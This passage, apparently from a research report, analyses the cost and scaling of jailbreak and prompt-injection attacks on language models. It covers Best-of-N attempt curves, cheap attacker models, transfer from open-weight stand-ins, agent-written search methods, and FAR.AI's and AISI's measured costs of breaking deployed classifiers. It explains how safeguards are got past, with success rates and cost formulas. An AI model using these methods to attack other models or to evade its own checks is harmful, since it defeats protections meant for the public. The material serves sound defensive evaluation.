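The last two columns assume that the totals cover all 159 requests. Hughes and colleagues don't specify this, but otherwise a single short attempt would have cost nearly nine cents, far too much at GPT-4o's prices. The totals rise in proportion to the number of attempts, even though a search stops making attempts on a request once one succeeds. The early attempts probably cost more than the table shows and the late ones less, so the real total likely rises less steeply.

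The successful prompts were also unreliable. When Hughes and colleagues sent one again, it worked only about 20% of the time, so an attacker who wants to repeat a result has to pay for about five attempts on average.

Spending more on development can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with opening text prepared in advance, and on four models the combination matched the results of 6,000 plain attempts with 17 to 85 times fewer. In the cost equation, this raises F and greatly lowers n. That trade suits an attacker with many requests, who can spread the development cost over all of them.

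### Predicting the results of a larger budget

If the curve has a stable shape, a developer can estimate the effect of a large attack from a small test. Hughes and colleagues fitted their equation to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate after 10,000. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text, though the predictions were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break.

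Schaeffer and colleagues improved on this by estimating the spread of p directly and calculating the curve from it. In tests on synthetic data, their method recovered the exponent with about a tenth of the error. They also explained an exception in the Best-of-N results. The success rate against Llama 3 8B had risen faster than any power law because every request had succeeded within the budget, leaving no group of very hard requests to slow the curve.

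Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assumed that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The unbroken share then falls as N^(−α), where α is the parameter that controls how many requests have a p near zero. After n attempts per request, the forecast for a larger number N is

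unbroken share at N = unbroken share at n × (n/N)^α

Feng and colleagues tested three attacks on two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes each request's true success rate equals its observed rate, was off by 12.04 points. It treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible, but many such requests succeed within the next 900. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the simpler method predicted success on 77% of requests, Feng and colleagues predicted 89%, and the true figure was 93%.

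A developer who stops after 100 tests may badly underestimate an attacker who can afford 1,000 attempts. The developer can correct this estimate cheaply, but the correction assumes that the attacker uses the same method on similar requests.

### Is it really a power law?

Two studies from 2026 disagree about what happens at larger budgets. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that adding an adversarial string to each request can change the law itself. Without the string, the unbroken share falls as a power of the number of attempts k. With a strong enough string, it follows

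C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk)

where C, ν and μ are constants. The exponential factor eventually dominates, so success rises much faster than under a power law.

This crossover happens if the string raises p above some positive minimum for every request, including the hardest, which makes μ positive. With a minimum of 1%, for instance, no more than 1% of requests would remain unbroken after 460 attempts. If some requests still have a p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law continues. Halder and colleagues saw the crossover on a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, but a stronger model they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 still followed the power law under attack.

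Biroli disputes both the power law and the explanation for the crossover. He made 10,000 randomly altered attempts at each of 400 requests and found that the exponent rose from 0.1 at the start to more than 2 after a few hundred attempts, with no sign of levelling off. At an exponent of 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves the share of requests still unbroken, while at 2 it cuts that share to a hundredth.

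Biroli's explanation is that p follows a roughly log-normal distribution, which has fewer extremely hard requests than a power law requires. On two Qwen models, his formula predicted the results of 10,000 attempts from the first 100 more accurately than the beta distribution did. The two methods agreed up to a few hundred attempts, so his result is compatible with the good forecasts Feng and colleagues made for 1,000 attempts.

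Biroli's explanation for the crossover is that any test set has a hardest request. Once the search has broken all the others, the curve for the set is the curve for that one request, which is exponential. To check this, he repeated the analysis on random subsets of different sizes. The crossover came later in larger subsets, as expected if it results from the size of the test set. A fixed minimum for p would have put it in about the same place each time.

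This is good evidence that some reported crossovers are artefacts, but it doesn't settle whether the same is true for the attacks Halder and colleagues studied. Biroli mostly used random noise, and his theory excludes optimised strings such as those from GCG. A string that makes every request easier could still produce a real crossover, at least on a weak model.

Biroli's steepest exponents also depend on a lenient judge. In a human audit of one model's replies, only 14% of those the lenient judge flagged were actually harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. With the stricter judge, the exponent still rose, but requests took far more attempts to succeed. Much of the apparent success at small budgets was therefore useless to an attacker.

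A power law is an adequate summary for budgets up to about 1,000 attempts. Beyond that, it may understate what an attacker gains, as the Best-of-N forecasts that came out too low also suggest. No one has published comparable curves for a current flagship model with all its classifiers in place, so the exponent for such a model, which matters most to developers, is unknown.

### Comparing attacks at equal budgets

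Success depends on the number of attempts, so a success rate means little unless the budget is reported with it. A method that breaks 90% of requests in 1,000 attempts may be worse than one that breaks 60% in five. The early comparison between GCG and PAIR had this problem because GCG had a far larger budget.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, retested 11 attacks with the same limit on calls to the target. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, in which an attacker model explores a branching tree of attempts, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N had overtaken it, with 96.0% against 91.5% for TAP. Feng and colleagues observed a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini after only 15 attempts.

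How the methods rank also depends on the target model. Averaged over five targets, Best-of-N succeeded on 81.3% of requests within 100 calls and beat six of the seven methods that used an attacker model. But on GPT-4o alone, it succeeded on 54.5% and TAP on 85.0%. An automated judge scored the replies, so the absolute success rates are less certain than the changes in ranking.

He and colleagues counted target calls for practical reasons. Every attack on a hosted model has to call the target, but not every attack uses an attacker model or a judge. Outsiders can count calls exactly but can only guess how many operations a closed model performs. Calls also expose the attacker to rate limits and bans, unlike operations on the attacker's own computer.

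Counting only target calls also has a weakness, because it leaves out the cost of running the attacker model. The method that needed the fewest target calls in the retest averaged 3.9 per request, but it rewrote each request many times before sending it. He and colleagues therefore recorded attacker calls separately, and no method that used an attacker model was best on both measures.

Prices determine which of the two matters more. In the worked example, a target call cost about 36 times as much as an attacker call, so saving one target call would justify up to 35 extra attacker calls. As attacker models get cheaper and flagship prices stay roughly level, methods that do more of their work before contacting the target become better value. They also leave fewer failed attempts for the provider to notice. An attacker whose account lasts only 20 queries needs the method that works best within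 20, even if the budget would cover more.

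## Cheap models as attackers of stronger models

A cheap attacker model saves money only if it finds jailbreaks about as often as an expensive one would. Whether it does depends partly on how it is used. Most of the evidence is about models that converse with the target and revise their prompts based on its replies, as in PAIR. A cheap model can also stand in for the target, so that a jailbreak is developed on a downloaded model and then tried on the hosted one. A third use is writing new search software.

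### Success and the capability gap

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) measures how success depends on the difference in capability between attacker and target. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to test it.) The researchers tested more than 600 pairs, using 22 open-weight attacker models and 29 targets, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Models with safety training usually refuse to help attack another model, so the researchers first removed the attackers' refusals with a little extra training, which barely changed the attackers' general ability.

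The researchers tested each pair with up to four attack methods on 50 harmful requests, allowing up to 25 attempts per request. Two of the methods were PAIR and TAP. The others rephrased the request using persuasion techniques or worked up to it over several messages. A request counted as broken if any attempt succeeded, and the researchers kept the result of each pair's best method. They measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam with subjects from physics to law.

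Averaged over all targets, an attacker's success rate rose almost linearly with its exam score. The strongest attackers scored about 62% on the exam. Success against a target fell slowly as the target's own score approached 62%, and quickly above that.

Panfilov and colleagues then fitted a line for each target:

logit(success rate) = k · [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] + b

The term in brackets is the capability gap, which is zero when both models score the same and negative when the target scores higher. Because of the logit, a rise from 90% to 95% on the exam changes the gap nearly four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%. The median line has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, so an attacker that scores the same as its target jailbreaks it on about 31% of requests.

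Qwen2.5 7B scored about 45% on the exam and Qwen2.5 72B about 63%. With that gap, on the median line, the 7B model would jailbreak the 72B model on 12% of requests, and the 72B model would jailbreak the 7B model on about 60%.

A weak attacker therefore often costs more per success, even though each call is cheaper. In the earlier example, an attacker call cost $0.00010 and a target call $0.00358. If replacing the weak attacker with a model as capable as the target raises the success rate from 12% to 31%, each success costs less unless the new attacker costs more than about 60 times as much per call. The threshold is this high because target calls make up nearly all of the cost when the attacker is weak.

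Saving money on the judge seems less risky. Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two fixed attackers and varied the judge. A stronger judge was better at picking the most promising prompt, but the share of requests jailbroken within 25 attempts hardly changed. However, they used a separate, reliable judge to identify the successes afterwards, and a real attacker would still need some way to recognise a working jailbreak.

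### Outliers and the forecast for humans

Four early Llama models (three sizes of Llama 2, and Llama 3 8B) were much harder to break than their benchmark scores predicted, even for far more capable attackers. Panfilov and colleagues suspect their safety training is the reason. Llama 2 is known for refusing even harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B appears to have been trained against attacks. Later Llama models were about as hard to break as their scores predicted.

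The line fits well partly because the researchers left these four models out when they calculated the fit. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reports a much weaker link. He finds an R² of 0.097 between a target's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks, so capability explains only about a tenth of the variation. He credits the improvements in safeguards to engineering effort. Panfilov and colleagues tested mostly bare models with the same safety instructions, which would hide much of the difference that a developer's effort makes.

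They also used the median line to forecast how human testers will fare, assuming that a human attacker is equivalent to a model scoring 89.8% on the exam. By the formula, such a person would break about 49% of requests on a target that scores 85%, but only 11% on one that scores 95%. The forecast uses no data on people attacking models. It also leaves out people's ability to carry a trick they discovered on one request over to the next, which the researchers acknowledge people do well.

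Exam scores are also an imperfect measure of attacking skill. Attack success correlated more strongly with scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than in science and engineering, perhaps because these attacks rely on persuasion. Special training could make a weak model a much better attacker without raising its exam score.

### What the 97% success rate counts

A later experiment seems to show that cheap models can jailbreak almost any model. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) reported an overall success rate of 97.14%. The four attackers were reasoning models, two open-weight (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 235B) and two small and hosted (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Mini). Each attacker held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets about each of 70 harmful requests. Three judges, GPT-4.1 and two models that were also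 targets (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3), scored every reply from 0 to 5 for harm. Only a 5, given for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow, counted as a jailbreak.

The 97.14% figure is 68 of the 70 requests. A request counted if any of the four attackers got a top-scoring reply from any of the nine targets at any point. Each of the 36 pairings produced ten replies per request, so every request had 360 chances. Because the figure pools all these chances, someone who wants to break a particular model needs that model's own rate instead.

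| Target | Requests broken, of 70 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 50 | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 61.4% |
| o4-mini | 24 | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 | 32.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2 | 2.9% |

*Requests that at least one of the four attackers broke, calculated from the percentages in Hagendorff and colleagues.*

These figures combine the results of four attackers, which differed just as widely. DeepSeek-R1 jailbroke at least one target on 63 requests, Grok 3 Mini on 61, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 50, and Qwen3 235B on only 9. Qwen3 kept revealing its strategy to the target, and sometimes dropped the attacker role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

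Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that jailbreaking has become cheap and open to non-experts. Their attacker models worked without supervision once a conversation had begun, but their starting instructions were developed through extensive testing. The models didn't appear to succeed when given only a brief order to jailbreak the target. The fixed cost F therefore still includes some skilled work, although an attacker has to do it only once.

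### How far the two studies agree

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once the 97% figure is set aside. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the most capable open-weight models of its time, and several of its targets were older or weaker. The capability-gap line predicts high success for such pairs. Similarly, *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong attacker, broke the older GPT-4o on 97.5% of requests, matching expert human testers.

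Hagendorff and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3 as an attacker, with the same instructions. V3 shares its base model with R1 but lacks R1's training in reasoning. The targets' replies to V3 had an average harm score of 0.89, compared with 1.85 for replies to R1. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different numbers of requests, but it suggests that an attacker's skill matters more than its size.

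The results for individual targets fit the line less well. Llama 3.1 70B was one of the least capable targets and one of the hardest to break, like the early Llama outliers. Claude 4 Sonnet resisted nearly all attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, released at about the same time, was jailbroken on most requests. The capability gap between attacker and target is useful for predicting which attacker will do better against a given target, but it predicts poorly which of two targets is safer, since that depends heavily on how each developer trained its model.

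A capable model can also be a bad attacker, as Qwen3 235B was. Panfilov and colleagues removed refusals from their attacker models, but Hagendorff and colleagues used theirs unmodified. One of those unmodified models, DeepSeek-R1, sometimes withdrew from a conversation on ethical grounds after a jailbreak had succeeded. Anyone can remove refusals from an open-weight model, so the results for unmodified attackers probably understate what those models can do.

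### Results against models from late 2026

The best recent comparison of cheap and expensive attackers concerns prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) rather than jailbreaks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 scenarios in which the attacker tried to make the target call an unrelated software tool. Sixteen copies of the attacker model worked together on each scenario, sharing notes and their best attempts so far. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, switched off the filters around Google's own models.

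| Attacker | Success on Gemini 3.6 Flash | Success on Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 85% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 89% | 3% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 91% | 3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97% | 13% |

*Share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded within 150 queries, from Kurakin and colleagues.*

An open-weight attacker did nearly as well as the best closed one against the older and smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash, but the open-weight attackers almost always failed against Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's strongest models. When Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios with a limit of 150 queries and in 34% with a limit of 320. None of the attackers had been specially trained for the task.

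If a target query costs 11.4 cents, as in the earlier example of a reply with 5,000 tokens of reasoning, 150 queries cost about $17. With an attacker model that costs nothing to run and succeeds 3% of the time, each success costs about $570. If Argon costs as much to run as the target, the total doubles to $34, but at a 13% success rate each success costs only about $260. Argon remains cheaper per success until it costs roughly three times as much to run as the target. The 3% represents about three scenarios, so the margin is uncertain, and agents that read long notes may use far more tokens than the target. Against Gemini 3.6 Flash, the free attacker is cheaper per success because Argon adds only a few percentage points to the success rate.

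A weak attacker can reuse some of a strong attacker's skill once it has been stored. Kurakin and colleagues kept a library of strategies that had worked in earlier runs. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target, the library raised the success rate of a Gemini 3.8 Flash attacker from 9% to 27%. It made no real difference to Argon, which succeeded in about 65% of scenarios either way. When Argon could add its own discoveries to the library as it worked, its success rate rose to 95%.

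The same tests support Davies's view that capability alone doesn't protect a target. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 do well on standard benchmarks, but even the weakest Gemini attacker succeeded against each of them in more than 90% of scenarios. Deployed filters can also affect the outcome. As an attacker, GLM-5.3 succeeded in only 6 of 80 scenarios from another test set against Gemini 3.6 Flash with all its usual defences, though it had just 25 queries for each scenario.

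Training a model specifically to attack can make it a better attacker than its general ability would suggest. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI built from GPT-5.5 and trained, mainly on prompt injection, against models that were learning to resist. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found more successful attacks than either human testers or the original GPT-5.5 with the same tools. On the easier of ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 kept pace with GPT-Red, but on the harder ones it stalled while GPT-Red continued to make progress.

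Few attackers could pay for that training, which used about as much computation as OpenAI's reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, but smaller efforts can work too. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey whose later version covers work up to 2026, cites trained attackers with only 1 billion parameters that jailbroke much larger models. But Panfilov and colleagues note that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones, so the attacker may have to pay for training again.

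Developers can use the same tool for defence. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and GPT-Red's success rate against it fell below 4%. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had submitted to a 2025 competition. This fits the forecast that human attackers will lose ground, but the attacks were old and nobody had adapted them to the new model.

### Developing attacks on an open model

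An attacker who tests jailbreaks on a downloaded model instead of the hosted target pays only for computing time, and no provider sees the failed attempts. This saves money only if the jailbreak also works on the target. Strings that Ehghaghi and colleagues developed on a very small model levelled off at 15% success on a larger one, and other recent results suggest that a large difference between the two models generally makes jailbreaks less likely to transfer.

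*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) describes a search that evolved conversation templates against several open-weight models and replayed the successful ones on the others. The largest model was much less vulnerable to templates evolved against the other models. A jailbreak that works on a weak model may not work on a strong one, so a larger stand-in is the better choice for an attacker targeting a flagship model.

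Image attacks developed on a small model can do little against larger ones. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack image that was developed on an open model with 7 billion parameters and tested on two closed models. The image raised the attack success rate against GPT-5 from 24% to 26% but lowered it against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 30% to 20%. The researchers attribute these results to the difference in size, but they could not afford to repeat the work on an open model as large as the targets.

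A stand-in's size may partly be a proxy for its similarity to the target. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that a jailbreak is more likely to carry over if it works strongly on the model where it was developed and if the two models represent text internally in similar ways. Training the stand-in to imitate the target's answers to harmless questions made more jailbreaks carry over. Collecting those answers means paying the target's provider again, which reduces the saving.

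Attacks tuned closely to one model may transfer less well to others. An early version of GPT-Red found attacks against one model, and many of them failed when Wallace and colleagues tried them on eight others. GPT-Red had learned to look for each target's weaknesses. An attacker who wants a reusable jailbreak may therefore have to accept one that is less effective on any single model.

### Designing new search methods

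An attacker can have a model design a search method once, then use that method many times. *Claudini* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents read a library of more than 30 published attack methods, wrote improved versions and tested them repeatedly, with little human involvement. The agents wrote programs that, like GCG, use the target's weights to search for jailbreaks.

One target was an open-weight classifier from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters. The attacks were tested on 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the agents had not seen. The best existing method made the classifier wrongly approve 47.5% of them, while methods from two separate runs with Claude Opus 4.6 reached 75% and 80%. Each attack had a budget of 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would take 50 minutes of computing and cost about 83 cents at the processor speed and rent assumed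 earlier.

The researchers also compared four agents on a more abstract task, making a small open model produce a random sequence of tokens. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, did as well as Claude Opus 4.6. Their best methods had average errors of 0.24 and 0.26 on new sequences, a difference far smaller than the spread of the results. GPT-5.5 did much worse, with an error of 2.10 after the researchers excluded a shortcut it had found. GLM-5.1, also open-weight, had an error of 3.64, worse than the 2.45 of an existing method with carefully tuned settings.

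The ranking was similar when the researchers used these methods for prompt injection against a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained to resist it. The methods from Kimi and Opus succeeded on all 50 test cases, GPT-5.5's best method on 92%, and the best tuned existing method on 82%. On the 8-billion-parameter version, Kimi led Opus 92% to 84%. An attacker has no clear reason to pay for a closed model for this task, but the choice of open model matters, as the difference between Kimi and GLM shows.

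Most of the improvement came from recombining published ideas and adjusting their settings. Opus had an error of 0.12 on its training sequences with the library, but 2.12 when it started from GCG alone. The larger limitation for an attacker is that all of these methods need the target's weights. They can break an open-weight classifier that a company has installed, but not the private classifiers around a hosted flagship model, unless an attack developed on another model also works on them.

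### The price and arrival of a capable attacker

When an attacker model tries to jailbreak a flagship model through conversation, the relevant price is that of an attacker nearly as capable as the flagship. Even if the attacker costs as much per call as the target, it only doubles the cost of an attempt, so anyone who can afford to query the target can probably afford a good attacker too.

Access is a bigger obstacle. Kurakin and colleagues could use Gemini 4 Argon as an attacker because they work for its developer and could remove its filters. An outside customer would have to get past a closed flagship model's safeguards, using an account that the provider can monitor and ban. Open-weight models don't have this obstacle, so when outsiders can use an equally strong attacker depends largely on how long open-weight models take to catch up.

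Estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from three to ten months. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, on an index that combines many benchmarks; its earlier estimate was three. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen, so the private tests probably better predict how a model will perform on an unfamiliar task.

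Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the delay in cybersecurity skills at 6 to 7 months. This may be the most relevant figure, because Kurakin and colleagues found that models that were better at exploiting software flaws also tended to be better at prompt injection. But they compared only five attackers, and GLM-5.3 was no better at attacking than Kimi K3 despite scoring much higher on the software test. Demanding work with an open-weight model can also be expensive. When Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 turn unreleased Firefox security fixes into working exploits, each exploit cost roughly $1,000.

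A new flagship may therefore have most of a year before an equally capable open-weight attacker model exists, and less if someone trains a weaker model specifically to attack it. After that, the price of using the attacker model falls five- to tenfold a year, at the rates Gundlach and colleagues measured. The person running the attack gains more from the arrival of such a model than from the later price cuts, since queries to the target will usually make up most of the cost by then. Older models that remain on sale are the most exposed, and Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers retest their existing systems whenever someone releases a substantially stronger open-weight model.

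## Measured costs of breaking deployed safeguards

Most of the experiments described so far attacked models without their providers' filters. In 2026, two research groups estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in hosted models with their safeguards on. FAR.AI put the cost at $58 for one leading model and at more than $14,000 for two others. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, got past Anthropic's classifiers for about $330 and OpenAI's for about $210. The two groups left out different parts of an attacker's costs.

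### FAR.AI's test

Timm and colleagues built static attacks from 67 building blocks, most adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random. An experienced red-teamer chose another 500, favouring blocks that tend to work.

The harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical questions that outside experts had reviewed, and half were simpler requests with an obviously harmful aim.

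Running all 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 queries per model, so the researchers used a three-stage filter to drop weak attacks early. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it for the domains where it succeeded on at least four. They then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests in each of those domains, again requiring success on at least half. The last stage used all 72 requests in the domain, and an attack that succeeded on at least 75% of them, FAR.AI's threshold, counted as universal for that model and domain.

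| Model | Random attacks that worked, of 1,000 | Expert-built attacks that worked, of 500 | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

*Results from Timm and colleagues, July 2026. An attack "worked" if it was universal in at least one domain. The last two costs are statistical lower bounds.*

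Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous flagships from Anthropic and OpenAI, also resisted every attack. But a newer model isn't always harder to break. In biology, ten expert-built attacks were universal on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four domains, and sometimes did worse.

About 6% of the random attacks worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert-built ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. Random search therefore needs about 16 candidates to break Grok and 56 to break Gemini, while someone with the expert's judgement needs one or two. Tokens then cost very little, and the expert's time becomes the main cost. Expert-built attacks did best against the same models and domains as random ones, which suggests that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

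The true counts may be higher, because the automated judges missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks overall and a third of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly across attacks, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% threshold, and in biology even a perfect attack would score only about 67%. The misses can't be spread quite that evenly, since ten attacks reached the threshold in biology on Grok 4.3. Still, the random search's failure to find a universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of a good defence than it looks. The clean results for Anthropic and OpenAI seem sounder, because people who checked 200 replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 by hand found no jailbreaks that the judges had missed.

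### The cost formula

The $58 and $278 are simple averages. FAR.AI spent about $3,650 on the random search against Grok 4.5 and found 63 universal jailbreaks, or $58 each. For cyberattacks alone, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an average of $24. The overall average is higher because it includes the spending on all five domains but counts each jailbreak once, even if it works in several domains.

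Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak in one domain. This attacker takes candidates in random order and tries each on eight requests. A candidate that succeeds on at least four goes on to a confirmation test of 103 requests, and the attacker stops at the first one that passes with 75% or more. The expected cost is

c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × R

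The first term, c, is the average price of one attempt, calculated from the tokens used and the target's list price. The term in square brackets is the average number of attempts per candidate, where s is the share of candidates that survive the first eight requests. If 7% survive, a candidate takes about 15 attempts on average.

The number 103 comes from a standard calculation of sample size. It is the smallest test that can tell a jailbreak with an 85% success rate from one with 75%, with a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the weaker one and an 80% chance of accepting the stronger one:

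[(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]² ≈ 103

V/W is the average number of candidates the attacker has to test to find one jailbreak. V is the number tested, here 1,000. Each candidate has a weight w, its estimated chance of passing both the first screen and the confirmation test, and W is the sum of these weights. With 50 solid jailbreaks among 1,000 candidates, V/W is 20. A borderline candidate that succeeded on exactly 75% of requests counts as a little over a third of a jailbreak, while one at 80% counts almost in full.

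The last term, R, raises the cost when the working jailbreaks resemble each other:

R = Σᵤ Σᵥ wᵤ wᵥ ρᵤᵥ / Σᵥ wᵥ²

The indices u and v run over all the candidates, and ρᵤᵥ is the overlap between the building blocks of two candidates, from 0 for none to 1 for identical sets. For ten equally good jailbreaks, R is 1 if they share no building blocks, 2.8 if each pair overlaps by 20%, and 10 if all ten use the same blocks.

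| Model and attacker | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, with screening | $102 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5, no screening | $719 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | $307 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screening | $3,300 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |

*Expected cost of finding one universal jailbreak, from Timm and colleagues. An attacker who doesn't screen runs all 103 requests on every candidate.*

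Screening cuts the cost roughly 5- to 11-fold, because most candidates are useless and eight requests are usually enough to show it.

For Grok in cyber, the simple average is $24 and the formula gives $206. The gap must come from the discount for borderline candidates, the full confirmation test for every survivor, and R. Needing only one jailbreak doesn't explain it, because when candidates come in random order, the expected cost of the first success is about the same as the average cost per success, as in the formula c/p. The adjustments also make cyber, Grok's cheapest domain by the simple average, the most expensive of the four, probably because many of the working cyber attacks were closely related or only just met the threshold for success.

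R is the most debatable of these adjustments. An attacker who draws from this pool at random will find one of ten working candidates just as quickly whether or not they resemble each other. Similarity matters more to the defender, who may be able to block ten variants of one idea with a single fix. The figures without R would be lower, and they are arguably a better estimate of what the attacker pays.

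Other choices also change the dollar amounts. Timm and colleagues varied how finely the confirmation test has to distinguish good jailbreaks from borderline ones. The test needed from 21 to 441 requests, and the cost rose roughly in proportion. Setting a higher threshold for "universal" lowered the estimated cost because a higher threshold takes fewer requests to check. Grok was the cheapest model to break and Gemini the second cheapest under every setting.

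The formula counts only the cost of the target's tokens. It leaves out the three judging calls for each reply, the accounts, and the work of building the toolkit. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone without their toolkit, the figures measure relative difficulty rather than absolute price.

### The $14,200 bound

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, no candidate worked, so the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues instead used a statistical upper limit for W. If a share r of all possible combinations worked, the chance that 1,000 random ones would all fail is (1−r)^1000, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.3%, or three in 1,000. They therefore set W to 3, which means an attacker has to try about 334 candidates on average.

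The bound depends on how many combinations FAR.AI tried. If FAR.AI had tried only 100 random combinations and found nothing, the same method would have given a bound of about $1,400. With 10,000 failures, it would have given $142,000. A model barely robust enough to survive 1,000 attempts therefore gets the same figure as one that no combination can break.

It is also a bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker would pay less. If exactly three candidates in 1,000 work, an attacker who spends a tenth of the average has about a 10% chance of finding one.

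Running 334 candidates through all 103 requests takes about 34,400 attempts, so the $14,200 bound works out to 41 cents per attempt. At $50 per million output tokens, the earlier price of Anthropic's Fable line, 41 cents pays for about 8,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. That is plausible for a long reply from an expensive model, though a refusal should usually be shorter.

FAR.AI seems to have applied one price to every model. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same $14,200 bound in biology, even though their attempts cost much less. The first stage of the random search took 40,000 queries per model, so FAR.AI paid at most 9 cents per query for Grok and 13 cents for Gemini. At 9 cents, the bound for Grok in biology would be about $3,100.

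The bound also seems to ignore the saving from screening, because it is $14,200 with or without screening. An attacker who gave up on each candidate after eight requests could test 334 candidates with about 2,700 requests, which would cost about $1,100 at 41 cents per request.

FAR.AI's claim that the cost of breaking a model varies "over a hundredfold" compares an average for Grok with a lower bound for Fable 5 that assumes a higher price and no screening. Comparing the number of candidates needed avoids the difference in price. Grok takes 16 on average and Fable 5 takes at least 334, which is at least about 21 times as many. Fable 5 is clearly harder to break, and the true gap could be far larger, but the test can't measure it.

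### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI built the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a proposed industry benchmark, around the same attacks. Under version 1.0, no known or easily found form of these attacks should reliably get a model to give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues based this requirement on what developers already do. Every weakness they found belongs to a known class of attack, and at least one leading developer already uses a publicly described defence against each class. They recommend layered safeguards, including monitors that read the model's reasoning.

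A model that fails the standard is open to attacks that its competitors can stop. Passing is much less informative, because the standard tests a fixed list of attacks and leaves out adaptive ones. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, says in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services.

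The standard also reflects a concern about the weakest model on the market. If Fable 5 refuses a request, the attacker can try Grok next, so when several models can do a task, the attacker can choose the one that costs least to break. The July figures predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but FAR.AI plans to update the results as developers release new models.

### AISI's automated attack

In February 2026, AISI published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which describes an adaptive attack that runs without human help once started. Its only feedback is whether the provider blocked each attempt. According to the paper, it was the first automated attack known to succeed against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and the first to beat OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 without starting from human-written attacks. Both companies confirmed this as far as they knew.

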